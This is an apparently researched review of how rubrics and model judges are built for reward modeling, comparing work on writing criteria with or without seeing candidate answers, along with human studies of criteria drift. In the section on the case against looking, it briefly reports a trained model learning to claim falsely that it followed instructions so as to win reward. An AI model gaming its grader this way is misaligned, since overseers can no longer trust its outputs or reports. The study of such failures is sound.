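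Mistakes in the reward do the most damage among the answers that score highest. Under the usual training objective, the trained model gives an answer y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀(y) is the answer's probability before training, r(y) is its reward, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. With β = 0.1, raising an answer's reward from 0.5 to 1.0 multiplies its weight by e⁵, or about 148. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, conclude that a rubric mainly has to rank the best answers correctly. It can't do that if several good answers meet every criterion and tie, which is one reason to look at answers while writing it.

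Some generators read only the instruction. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a judge called EvalPlanner that writes an evaluation plan, carries it out on two answers and gives a verdict. To make the training data, they had a model write five plans per instruction without seeing the answers, so that each plan would contain only the steps for evaluating, not the evaluation itself. The model then carried out each plan eight times and learned to prefer the runs that reached the right verdict. The finished judge, however, receives the instruction and both answers together, so the answers are in its context when it writes a plan.

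In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, Liu and Wang (2026) also hide the answers from the generator when their system, ReVeR, is in use. The generator identifies what the user wants, what is mandatory, and how an answer could fail while looking relevant. It then writes roughly five criteria, each either a hard rule (met or not) or a principle (scored from 0 to 100). The judge reads one answer at a time and can run short programs to check things like word limits. Meeting one more hard rule always outweighs any score on the principles.

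To train ReVeR, Liu and Wang started from 41,388 preference pairs, each with two answers to one instruction and a label for the better one. A larger model wrote a rubric from the instruction and scored the two answers in separate runs, without the label. Liu and Wang kept the pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, 73% of the total, and trained two small models to imitate the rubrics and the judgments. They call this label-blind distillation.

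The answers still influence which rubrics are kept, just as existing code influences which tests are kept when a tool discards those that fail. But this filter relies on an external label, so it can discard a rubric that rewards the worse answer.

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated rubrics from the answers. They gave a model the preferred and rejected answers, with their labels, and asked for criteria that explained the preference. They then had the same model judge the same answers with each rubric, and dropped the rubrics that didn't reproduce the labels. This test is easy to pass because the model wrote the criteria to fit those answers.

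A new generator then learned from the surviving rubrics. It reads only the instruction, so it can't copy incidental details from an answer, which should limit the harm. It may still learn a general tendency to write criteria that distinguish one answer from another.

Liu and colleagues credit the comparison and the filter for a rise in average judging accuracy from 57.7% to 70.1%. The lower figure comes from an untrained model, so training itself may explain part of the rise. ReVeR's training, which involves no comparison of answers, produced a similar rise, from 57.0% to 68.1%, on a different base model and partly different benchmarks.

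### The case against looking

Liu and Wang argue that comparing answers reveals only what differs between them. The rubric can omit a requirement that every observed answer meets or that every one violates.

Suppose a shop wants a help page in Spanish saying that orders of 50 or more ship free. The rubric writer reads four sample pages. All four are in Spanish, all four wrongly say that orders must be over 50, and two include a table of fees. Comparing them suggests a criterion about tables but none about Spanish or about an order of exactly 50. The rubric therefore fails from the start to catch the mistake all four pages share. Leaving out Spanish does no harm at first, but a model trained on this rubric could switch to English without losing points.

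To test the argument, Liu and Wang compared generated rubrics with expert ones from *RubricBench*, a benchmark by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026). The other two generators, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, were both trained on rubrics based on comparing answers; Rubric-RM was trained on OpenRubrics. Recall is the share of expert criteria that a generated rubric covers, and precision is the share of generated criteria that match an expert one. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

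| Generator | Chat: recall | Chat: precision | Chat: F1 | Instruction following: recall | Instruction following: precision | Instruction following: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | 28.9 | 20.3 | 22.8 | 43.8 | 26.4 | 32.2 |
| Rubric-ARM | 25.3 | 24.2 | 23.6 | 41.0 | 31.9 | 34.9 |
| ReVeR | 31.1 | 37.5 | 32.1 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 46.3 |
| ReVeR, rewarded for separating pairs | 27.4 | 29.3 | 27.0 | 39.2 | 39.0 | 38.1 |

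ReVeR came closest to the experts on every measure. If comparing answers makes a generator miss requirements, ReVeR's main advantage should be in recall, but its recall was only 2 to 3 points above Rubric-RM's, while its precision was 13 to 16 points above Rubric-ARM's. The main difference was that the generators that had learned from comparisons added criteria the experts hadn't asked for.

The comparison also has serious confounds. ReVeR learned from a different teacher model, reasons about the task before writing, and has a prompt that limits it to criteria that follow from the task. That prompt includes worked examples from RubricBench, which could teach it the experts' style even though Liu and Wang left the instructions from those examples out of the results. The experts also wrote their rubrics from the instructions alone, so a useful criterion that people could discover only by reading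 answers would count as an error. All three generators read only the instruction when they wrote the rubrics in this comparison, so the results show, at most, the effect of having learned from answer-derived rubrics.

The bottom row gives a cleaner comparison, since it starts with the same ReVeR generator. Liu and Wang trained it further with a reward of 1 when its rubric scored the preferred answer higher and 0 for a tie or a reversal. Agreement with the experts then fell on all six measures. The generator wrote fewer hard rules, which often leave two answers tied, and more principles, whose finer scores break ties. On instruction following, the share of hard rules fell from 66% to 53%. Many of the expert criteria that disappeared were explicit demands, such as writing entirely in Spanish, and the new principles named generic qualities such as accuracy.

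This generator never read the answers either. Its reward alone pushed it toward criteria that separate answers and away from criteria that state the task. Someone who looked only at its accuracy at picking the better answer would have missed this drift, because accuracy on the same instructions barely changed: it went from 52.7% to 52.3% on chat and from 61.0% to 62.1% on instruction following.

The drift did no consistent harm to models trained with these rubrics as the reward. The original generator gave a slightly better average benchmark score with DPO (57.9 against 57.4), but the altered one gave a better score with online reinforcement learning (57.4 against 56.6). Both generators beat Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, but ReVeR's judge, unlike theirs, can run programs. A model trained online against Rubric-ARM learned to claim that it had followed the instructions. It made this claim in 56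 of 541 answers, compared with 1 before training. Such a claim about a word limit can't mislead a judge that counts words with a program.

### The case for looking

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, treat a requirement as anything whose absence makes an answer fail. Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), uses four models of different sizes to produce answers of varying quality to an instruction. A much larger model reads these answers and writes a checklist of all the ways they might fail, with a weight for each item. For comparison, the same large model writes "direct" checklists from the instruction alone.

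The researchers rated both kinds of checklist for 50 instructions, and GPT-4o rated them blind for 500. A natural checklist contains only what the instruction implies, and each item in an atomic checklist tests one thing.

| Rated by | Checklist | Naturalness | Objectiveness | Comprehensiveness | Atomicity | Preferred overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Direct | 94.9 | 88.5 | 74.0 | 68.0 | 38.0 |
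| Researchers | From answers | 93.9 | 91.9 | 82.0 | 90.0 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Direct | 88.0 | 88.9 | 69.2 | 98.6 | 40.6 |
| GPT-4o | From answers | 85.1 | 89.7 | 64.8 | 99.0 | 51.2 |

Both sets of ratings favored the answer-derived checklists overall. The researchers preferred 28 answer-derived checklists and 19 direct ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. GPT-4o preferred 256 and 203, a gap less likely to be due to chance. Both rated the direct checklists as more natural, as we would expect if reading answers brings in criteria that the instruction doesn't imply. The ratings differed on comprehensiveness, the quality most relevant to Liu and Wang's argument. The researchers rated the answer-derived checklists 8 points higher on it, while GPT-4o rated them about 4 points lower.

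Viswanathan and colleagues also trained a model with each kind of checklist and tested it on three benchmarks of instruction following.

| Model | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench: constraints met | FollowBench: answers meeting all constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 71.4 |
| Direct checklists | 75.8 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 72.8 |
| Checklists from answers | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 75.3 |

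(Viswanathan and colleagues state an IFEval average of 76.9 for direct checklists, but the four scores behind it average 75.8.)

Training on answer-derived checklists worked better on IFEval and FollowBench, while direct checklists led by a negligible 0.2 on InFoBench. This is the best evidence for looking at candidate answers before writing a checklist, because the same model wrote both kinds and the benchmarks weren't built around either. But the gains are only 2 to 3 points, and Viswanathan and colleagues say that their trained models varied moderately on IFEval, so small gaps there are probably noise.

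*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. A model wrote rubrics with and without seeing eight sample answers, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then used the rubrics to choose between two other answers. The comparisons came from JudgeBench, which contains difficult questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, and PPE, which contains people's preferences between chatbot answers.

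| Model and benchmark | No rubric | Rubric from the instruction | Rubric with sample answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 55.6% | 42.9% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 67.1% | 55.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 57.4% | 41.5% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 66.9% | 56.7% | 65.9% |

Sample answers improved the rubrics by 9 to 24 points. But the improved rubrics beat having no rubric in only one of the four settings, so undoing the harm of a bad rubric accounted for much of the improvement.

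It's also unclear what the writer gained from the samples. Many JudgeBench questions have a right answer, and a good sample can contain it. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues varied who wrote the samples for their full method, a more elaborate process for refining rubrics. Accuracy was 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone, 72.4% with samples from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, and 73.3% with samples from both. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o benefits from seeing a different style of reasoning. Another explanation is that Gemini solved more of the problems, in which case the samples worked partly as an answer key.

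In the full method, if more than two of the eight samples meet a criterion, the generator treats it as too broad and splits it into finer ones. This rule would treat "is written in Spanish" as too broad if most samples were in Spanish, which is close to what Liu and Wang warn about. The rule still helps with choosing between two answers, because a criterion that both meet can't decide between them. Both sides can have good results because Liu and Wang measured agreement with statements of the task, while Shen and colleagues measured success at telling answers apart.

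*Chasing the Tail* adds evidence about which answers are worth reading when revising a rubric. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric from each instruction, then revised it after comparing two sampled answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a small model with each version of the rubrics and had GPT-4.1 compare the trained model's answers with those of a stronger model. On medical questions, the trained model won 21.7% of these comparisons with the original rubrics, 22.4% after one revision based on answers from a weaker model, 26.5% after one revision based on answers from a stronger model, and 34.4% after four rounds of revision based on varied answers from strong models.

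GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners, which could inflate these gains. HealthBench is a useful cross-check because its criteria come from physicians. The HealthBench score rose from 0.300 to 0.351 after the four rounds but fell slightly, to 0.291, after the single revision based on weaker answers, so seeing just any pair of answers wasn't enough to improve it.

In one medical case, two sampled answers tied until the revised rubric required a statement that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis. Only one answer included that statement. Comparing the answers can't show whether the patient needs urgent imaging, so the new check could be an important requirement or just something that one answer happened to mention.

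### Sample answers and the graded answer

A teacher who reads last year's essays before writing a marking scheme learns which mistakes students tend to make. If the teacher instead writes the scheme while looking at one student's essay and then uses it to mark that essay, the scheme may require the examples that student happened to choose. Both schemes are answer-derived rubrics, but only in the second case had the teacher seen the candidate answer before writing the scheme used to mark it.

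Most of the evidence for looking comes from sample answers, while the risk of a fitted check comes mainly from seeing the graded one. The systems differ in what their rubric writers read:

| System | What the rubric writer reads | Whether those answers are later graded |
|---|---|---|
| EvalPlanner, making training data | Instruction only | – |
| EvalPlanner, in use | Instruction and two answers | Yes |
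| OpenRubrics, making training data | Instruction and labelled answers | Yes, by the filter |
| OpenRubrics, in use | Instruction only | – |
| ReVeR | Instruction only | – |
| RLCF | Instruction and sample answers | No |
| *Chasing the Tail* | Instruction and sample answers | No |
| Shen and colleagues | Instruction and sample answers | No |

None of the comparisons described here isolates the effect of seeing the graded answer. OpenRubrics and EvalPlanner both deal with that exposure, but the OpenRubrics result comes from comparing a trained model with an untrained one, and EvalPlanner hid the answers from the plan writer as a design choice. Liu and Wang tested what generators learn from exposed rubrics, and the other three studies tested the use of sample answers.

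For software tests, by contrast, researchers have shown models the program under test and measured how much this harms the tests they write. It's reasonable to expect a similar effect with rubrics, but we can't estimate its size from these results.

A fairly simple experiment could measure this contamination. The same model would write three rubrics for each answer: one from the instruction alone, one after reading a different answer of similar quality, and one after reading the answer to be graded. If wrong answers score higher on rubrics written from them than on rubrics written from another answer, seeing the graded answer caused the difference. The researchers would also need to grade other correct answers to check whether the rubrics reject them.

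The line between the two exposures blurs when one model writes both the samples and the graded answers. If a model habitually reads "50 or more" as "more than 50", the mistake will probably appear in both. A rubric writer who accepts it from the samples will then reward it in the graded answer without having seen that answer. RLCF took some of its samples from a close relative of the model it trained. In the JudgeBench experiment, GPT-4o wrote every graded answer as well as half of the samples. (The judge's preference for its own answers can't have decided those cases, because GPT-4o had written both answers in each pair.)

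Sample answers from other models reduce this risk. Human rubric writers also tend to change their criteria as they read outputs, and reading the samples lets them make those changes before they see any answer they will grade.

### How far unexposed rubrics fall short

A rubric can be poor even if its writer saw none of the answers. RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of answers chosen to be hard to judge. In some, the worse answer is at least one and a half times as long as the better one, or is more neatly formatted. For each instruction, two people independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Models then judged each pair with no rubric, with a rubric they had written from the instruction, or with the human-written rubric.

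| Model | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Human rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points over the models' own rubrics. Neither the people nor the models had seen the graded answers, so seeing them can't explain this gap. However, some human rubrics were spot-checked against other model answers, which is a mild form of exposure to sample answers. Newer models may have narrowed the gap, but among these seven, the stronger models were little better at writing rubrics.

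More computation didn't help either. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it generated 32 rubrics instead of 4. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, compared with 58.0% with a full rubric it had generated.

RubricBench also compared the criteria themselves. Five methods of prompting models for rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria from each method matched no human criterion. An unmatched criterion isn't necessarily wrong, but some clearly were. One user asked for Java code that would convert any SQL query into a form the MongoDB database system could use. The human rubric required the answer to admit that handling every case was unrealistic. The model's rubric omitted this and required specific software libraries and a specific code structure that the user hadn't requested.

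The model hadn't read any answers, so those demands presumably came from a solution it had imagined. A rubric fitted to an imagined answer can reject correct alternatives, just as one fitted to a real answer can. To prevent this, ReVeR's prompt instructs the generator not to turn one possible plan for an answer into a checklist.

Sometimes a sample answer would supply what the rubric writer overlooked. Another user asked, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human rubric checked whether the answer asked for the missing interest rate. A model's rubric instead checked the arithmetic under whatever rate the answer assumed, so the judge preferred an answer that made up a rate of 3% over one that asked for the rate. (The preferred answer also got the arithmetic wrong. It gave about $337,000, and the correct total at 3% is about $291,000.) A rubric writer who had read a sample that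 asked for the rate would probably have noticed that the question couldn't be answered without it.

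## How people change their criteria after seeing a case

Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, asked people to evaluate applicants for jobs such as police chief. Some applicants were streetwise and others were well educated, and the researchers varied whether a man or a woman had each set of strengths. Evaluators favored men for police chief and gave more weight to whichever strengths the man had, though they didn't see him as tougher or better educated than a woman with the same record. When evaluators had to commit to hiring criteria before learning an applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

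Criteria like these are fitted checks, and they are hard to spot. A police chief plausibly needs both education and street experience, so emphasizing either one looks reasonable if you see only one evaluator's criteria. The bias becomes visible only when researchers swap the applicants' genders and compare many evaluators.

*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) reports six studies of hiring and college admissions, covering race as well as gender, in which participants similarly inflated the value of their preferred applicant's qualifications. *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias* (Norton, Sommers and colleagues, 2006) found that people made such justifications while still evaluating the applicants, not only after they had decided.

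### What later experiments found

The police chief result didn't hold up. Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), in *Creative destruction in science*, repeated it with a much larger sample, adding material from a 2007 follow-up. Uhlmann was on the team. This time men slightly favored female applicants, by 0.13 standard deviations, and women had almost no preference. An applicant's gender had no overall effect on the hiring criteria. Participants who considered themselves highly objective did shift their criteria, but in favor of women, the reverse of the original finding. (Of 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 had expected male evaluators to prefer men.)

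Attitudes may have changed in 15 years, and participants may have guessed what the experiment was about. Tierney and colleagues found that people who had taken part in similar studies were more likely to favor women. Either explanation could account for the reversed preference even if people still bend criteria to suit their preferences. In that case, though, the men who favored women should have shifted their criteria toward the women's strengths, and overall they didn't. Because their preference was so small, they had little to justify, so this is only a weak test of the mechanism.

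The replication didn't repeat the experiment on committing to criteria in advance. *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019) comes closest to a large test of that idea. Parents and people who expected to become parents evaluated studies of whether day care or home care is better for children. One study assigned children to a type of care at random, and another matched similar children statistically. Some participants had to say which method they considered more valid before they learned the results. Participants who hadn't committed in this way tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs. Among those who had, prior beliefs didn't predict how they evaluated the methods, and the evidence changed their beliefs more.

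In their reanalysis of the data, Tierney and colleagues looked at people who believed home care was better but used day care or planned to. These people presumably hoped to learn that day care was just as good, but their ratings of the methods followed their beliefs instead. This result contradicted an earlier, smaller experiment. Someone writing a check may therefore bend the criteria just because they think the candidate is probably right, even if they have no wish to see it pass.

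This behavior can be reasonably defended. If somebody has good grounds for thinking home care is better, a study that finds the opposite is more likely to contain a mistake, so its method deserves a harder look. But if they then treat the study as a test of that belief, a favorable verdict adds less support than it seems to, because their rating of the method already depends on the belief.

### Criteria that people find by grading

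The hiring and child care experiments suggest writing criteria first, but people who evaluate AI outputs often find that they can't fully do this. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine software practitioners use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks, for up to 40 minutes. Most worked on a supplied task, in which a model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. GPT-4 suggested criteria from the instructions alone. Participants edited the suggestions and gave outputs a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen then chose the checks that best matched their grades.

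Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and describe it as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but also need to grade outputs to work out their criteria.

One of the changes concerned the model's instruction not to extract hashtags. Some outputs listed "Nike" when the tweet had said "#Nike". One participant thought that Nike shouldn't appear at all, while another wanted it listed without the symbol. The instruction allowed either reading, and the outputs exposed that ambiguity. EvalGen gave both participants the same check, which looked for the "#" character and so enforced only the second reading.

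Another change is harder to judge. Two participants had a criterion that the extracted items should be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output that included other words. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to pass outputs in which *most* items were proper nouns. The instructions asked for well-known entities that somebody could find in a source like Wikipedia, which has many articles on things that aren't proper nouns, so the original criterion may have been too strict. The participants may also have got used to outputs that failed it.

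Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine criteria before judging outputs. They doubt that more time would change this, and compare evaluation to a court of law, where new cases keep raising new questions. Nine people working mostly on one task are thin evidence for such a general claim. The study also contains some evidence against it, since eight of the nine were pleased to find that GPT-4's suggestions reflected the criteria they wanted, and GPT-4 wrote those suggestions without using any outputs. It seems that people could have stated most of their criteria in advance, but not all. The study didn't measure whether the later criteria were better than the earlier ones.

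Tool builders have largely accepted the finding anyway. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) criticizes evaluation tools that make users specify criteria upfront and presents one that derives the criteria from the outputs.

### Before and after reading the outputs

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) compared the criteria people wrote before and after seeing AI outputs. They recruited five dietitians, five math teachers and ten lay people who had received help with nutrition or math. Each participant worked on three tasks in their field, such as advising somebody with Crohn's disease or giving a student a hint. Participants spent about 10 minutes per task writing criteria from the prompt, then about 15 minutes reading three AI outputs and adding or revising criteria. Five language models from 2024 went through the same two stages.

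Adding up the averages that Szymanski and colleagues give for each theme produces these totals per participant or model:

| Group | All criteria: before | All criteria: added or revised after | Readability and layout: before | Readability and layout: added or revised after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietitians | 22.4 | 25.6 | 0 | 5.6 |
| Math teachers | 14.4 | 17.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Lay people, nutrition | 19.2 | 14.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
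| Lay people, math | 13.4 | 14.4 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Models, nutrition | 27.2 | 23.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Models, math | 25.8 | 17.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The experts wrote many criteria before they saw any output. Dietitians, for example, set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of fiber, and asked for follow-up questions about the user. They wrote nothing about readability or layout until they saw outputs. The later columns count only additions and revisions, so a fall in the number of criteria on another theme doesn't mean that people had abandoned it. Someone who had already required correct allergy information, for example, had less left to add.

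People often added criteria because an output had left something out or got something wrong. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling after an output recommended them. The models rarely added criteria for this reason. Their new criteria mostly described what the outputs already contained, and sometimes contradicted the experts. In the hint task, a teacher wanted the answer to stop after one step so that the student would finish it before seeing the next, but GPT-4o added a criterion that rewarded a breakdown of the next steps. GPT-4o and two of the other models had each written one of the three outputs for each task, so some of the models may have been describing their own work.

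Szymanski and colleagues also report that all the groups' criteria converged on features of the outputs. After reading an output that opened by saying a cereal was a poor choice, a dietitian required answers to say right away whether a product was ideal. Others asked for bulleted lists or an encouraging tone after seeing them in outputs. The totals support this for experts, who moved toward the lay people's interest in presentation. The models wrote fewer criteria about presentation after reading the outputs, but they converged on content. In nutrition, their criteria about managing a diet rose from 3.6 to 8.2, while almost every other theme stayed level or fell.

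Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this is genuine drift and how much is overfitting to particular outputs, but their experiment can't separate the two. Every participant wrote criteria before reading outputs, and no group spent the extra 15 minutes thinking without outputs, so some of the additions may just reflect more time. The researchers also didn't test whether either set of criteria led to more reliable scores. They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any output and return later to look for errors, which is sensible but untested. The models had minimal instructions and are now well out of date, so newer ones may be more critical.

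### Discoveries and accommodations

When someone adds a criterion after reading an answer, they may have discovered something about the task or fitted the criterion to that answer. Suppose a person grading the shop's help pages reads one that says the total of 50 includes tax. They hadn't thought about tax, but customers need to know, so they add the criterion "says whether the total includes tax". This is a discovery about the task, and it applies to every page. If they instead write "says that the total includes tax", they have also copied the page's answer, which may be wrong and which only the shop can confirm.

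Both sides of the argument have good evidence because seeing a case can teach people which questions to ask, but it can also change which answers they count as right. The practitioners grading tweets learned what to ask by reading outputs, while the evaluators in the original hiring experiment based the right answer on the applicant.

One way to check whether a criterion added after seeing an answer is sound is to ask somebody who hasn't read the answer whether they would require the same thing of any answer to the task. Szymanski and colleagues' data allow some comparisons of this kind. A model added a criterion about a cereal's high sugar content only after an output had mentioned it, but a dietitian had already asked for sugar content from the prompt alone, so the criterion was sound even though it came late. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by contrast, required an answer to name multiplying both sides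 by 4 as the next step in an equation. That criterion would fail a correct answer that started by finding a common denominator, an approach that one teacher wanted hints to mention.

Experts can also mistake their preferences for requirements of the task. After reading an overlong explanation of the discriminant (the part of the quadratic formula that determines how many real solutions there are), one teacher wrote that answers shouldn't describe what the discriminant does. Another teacher asked for its implications to be included. It would be hard to satisfy both, so at least one of these criteria is a preference.

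It also helps to check whether a new criterion makes the answer that prompted it pass or fail. If the answer fails, the criterion can't have been an excuse to pass it. The ban on paleo diets counted against the output that prompted it, whereas the switch from "all" to "most" proper nouns let outputs that had failed pass. Loosening a criterion can be right, but it needs a reason that would have been convincing before anyone saw the failures. A harsh criterion can still be too narrow, since a list of two banned diets won't catch a third that is just as risky.

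A grader who discovers that tax matters should also go back to the pages graded earlier, because it mattered for those too. Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers do this when they revise a marking scheme partway through a pile of assignments, and several of their own participants wanted to change earlier grades. One participant instead gave outputs bad grades just to stay consistent with previous ones. Those grades reflect a standard the grader no longer believes in, and automatic checks chosen to match them will apply the same standard.

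Rechecking every answer is necessary but doesn't prove that a criterion is sound. An evaluator who decides that a police chief needs education can apply this rule consistently to all the applicants, and the favored man will still win because the evaluator chose the rule to suit him. A better test is to keep the criterion fixed for the next group of applicants, whose strengths nobody knew when it was written. If the evaluator wants to change it again when a new favorite lacks a degree, it was chosen to suit the earlier favorite.

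When regrading everything is impractical, researchers can at least measure how far standards have moved. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated AI-generated research ideas in two waves and rated the same control idea both times. If someone's rating of the control rises from 4 to 5 and their average for the AI ideas rises from 4 to 5.5, only half a point of that increase counts as improvement. This correction assumes that the person's standards shifted equally for every idea, which one control can't confirm. The correction also can't show whether the new standard is better than the old one.

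## Judges that read an answer before solving the problem

A model judge without a rubric receives a question and a candidate answer in one prompt and returns a verdict. To judge well, it has to work out the right answer with the candidate already in its context. Anchoring is the influence of the visible answer on the verdict.

Suppose a customer of the shop buys two items at 25 each and asks what the order will cost. A model replies that the items come to 50, that 50 isn't over 50, that shipping therefore costs 5, and that the total is 55. A judge that checks this reply line by line will find every calculation and comparison correct, and can easily accept the mistaken rule that shipping is free only on orders over 50. A judge that first works out the total from the shop's policy gets 50 and then sees that 55 doesn't match.

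### GPT-4 and ten math questions

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provides an early demonstration. The paper examines how far GPT-4 could replace people in grading answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational questions. On ten math questions, GPT-4 compared answers from two much weaker models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, giving 20 verdicts. A verdict counted as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

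- With the default prompt, 14 of the 20 verdicts failed.
- With a prompt that told GPT-4 to solve the problem itself before grading, 6 failed.
- When GPT-4 first solved the problem in a separate prompt, and the judging prompt then included that solution as a reference, 3 failed.

Judges sometimes misgrade answers to problems they can solve. In one case, GPT-4 solved an elementary problem correctly when given only the question, but misjudged the answers to it. When Zheng and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to solve the problem first but left the candidate answers in view, its own working in many cases contained exactly the same mistake as the answer it was grading. Solving the problem first helps most if the judge does it before it sees a candidate answer.

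Ten questions provide little evidence, especially since each counts twice. The drop from 14 failures to 3 is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 6 and 3 could be.

A reference also helps only if the judge follows it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with different ones and found that judges often failed to apply a reference that contradicted the answer they would have given without it. Ignoring a false reference may be sensible, but a judge that does so can also ignore a true one when its own answer is wrong, which is when the reference would help most. This conflict should be rarer when the reference is the judge's own earlier answer, but such a reference can't correct mistakes the judge makes when solving the problem itself.

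### Checking a draft one question at a time

A model can also check a long answer in pieces. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced chain-of-verification, in which a model answers checking questions about its own draft and then revises it. For example, if the draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, one question would be where she was born, and the model would answer Chicago.

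The versions differ in what the model can see while it answers the questions:

- In the joint version, one prompt produces both the questions and their answers, with the draft in context.
- In the two-step version, a new prompt contains the questions but not the draft.
- In the factored version, each question gets its own prompt, without the draft or the other answers.
- "Factor+revise" adds a further prompt for each question, which compares the answer with the draft.

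(In the experiments on test writing by Konstantinou and colleagues, the faulty program stayed in view throughout, as the draft does in the joint version.)

Dhuliawala and colleagues tried the method on Llama 65B, which is now long out of date. The table gives the percentage of correct items for the two kinds of list. For biographies, it gives FActScore, which measures how much of the text an automatic fact-checker could support.

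| Method | Lists from Wikidata | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 17 | 12 | 55.9 |
| Joint | 29 | 15 | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 36 | 21 | – |
| Factored | 32 | 22 | 63.7 |
| Factor+revise | – | – | 71.4 |

Specific questions helped even when the model could see the draft. Only about 17% of the names in its Wikidata lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly, so it could evidently answer questions about facts it got wrong in its drafts. Hiding the draft added another 3 to 7 points on the lists and 2.9 on the biographies.

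The largest gain on biographies, 7.7 points, came from the explicit comparison. The model has to see the draft again for this step, but it has already answered the questions by then, so the draft can't influence those answers.

The draft still determines what the model asks about, much as a program can determine which inputs a tester tries. It can't supply the answers, but it prompts questions only about the claims it makes, not about what it left out.

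A question can also repeat the draft's claim, as the yes-or-no question "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" does and the open question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" doesn't. In the factored version, open questions gave 22% precision on the Wikipedia lists and yes-or-no questions gave 19%. The difference is small, but it fits the researchers' informal observation that ChatGPT tended to agree with facts phrased as yes-or-no questions, whether they were right or wrong.

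### When solving the problem first doesn't help

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) later repeated the comparison with newer judges in *Do Before You Judge*. They had 11 models judge answers from mostly weaker models on 21 tasks. All 11 called too many answers correct, exceeding the true share by 11 to 22 percentage points on average, depending on the judge. A judge's ability to solve a question was also a surprisingly poor predictor of whether it would correctly judge another model's answer to it.

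When each judge received its own earlier answer as a reference, the correlation between solving and judging rose by an average of 0.35. This means the verdicts depended more on the judge's own knowledge and less on the candidate answer, which doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. When the judge's own answer is wrong, this dependence makes it more likely to reject a correct candidate.

A judge can get some protection from this bias without solving the whole problem. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) studied models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a website, on a desktop computer or with a robot, such as putting the cheapest opaque phone case in a shopping cart. Some judges caught only half of the failures and wrote reasoning that justified the agent's actions. The bias appeared even when the agents ran on different models from the judge,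 so the judges can't just be favoring their own work.

Their remedy is to have the judge first describe what good performance would look like, using only the task and the opening screenshot. This description is in effect a short rubric, and the judge sees what the agent did only after writing it. The method raised failure detection by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14.

Solving the problem first failed badly in a harder setting. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open-weight models answered medical questions about images, such as X-rays, from five collections. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh conversation. The table averages the results over models and collections. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so a coin toss would score 50%.

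| Procedure | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the answer directly | 72.9% | 84.0% | 55.5% |
| Solve again without the answer, then compare | 89.6% | 94.8% | 52.6% |
| Describe the image without the answer, then judge | 58.9% | 74.5% | 57.8% |
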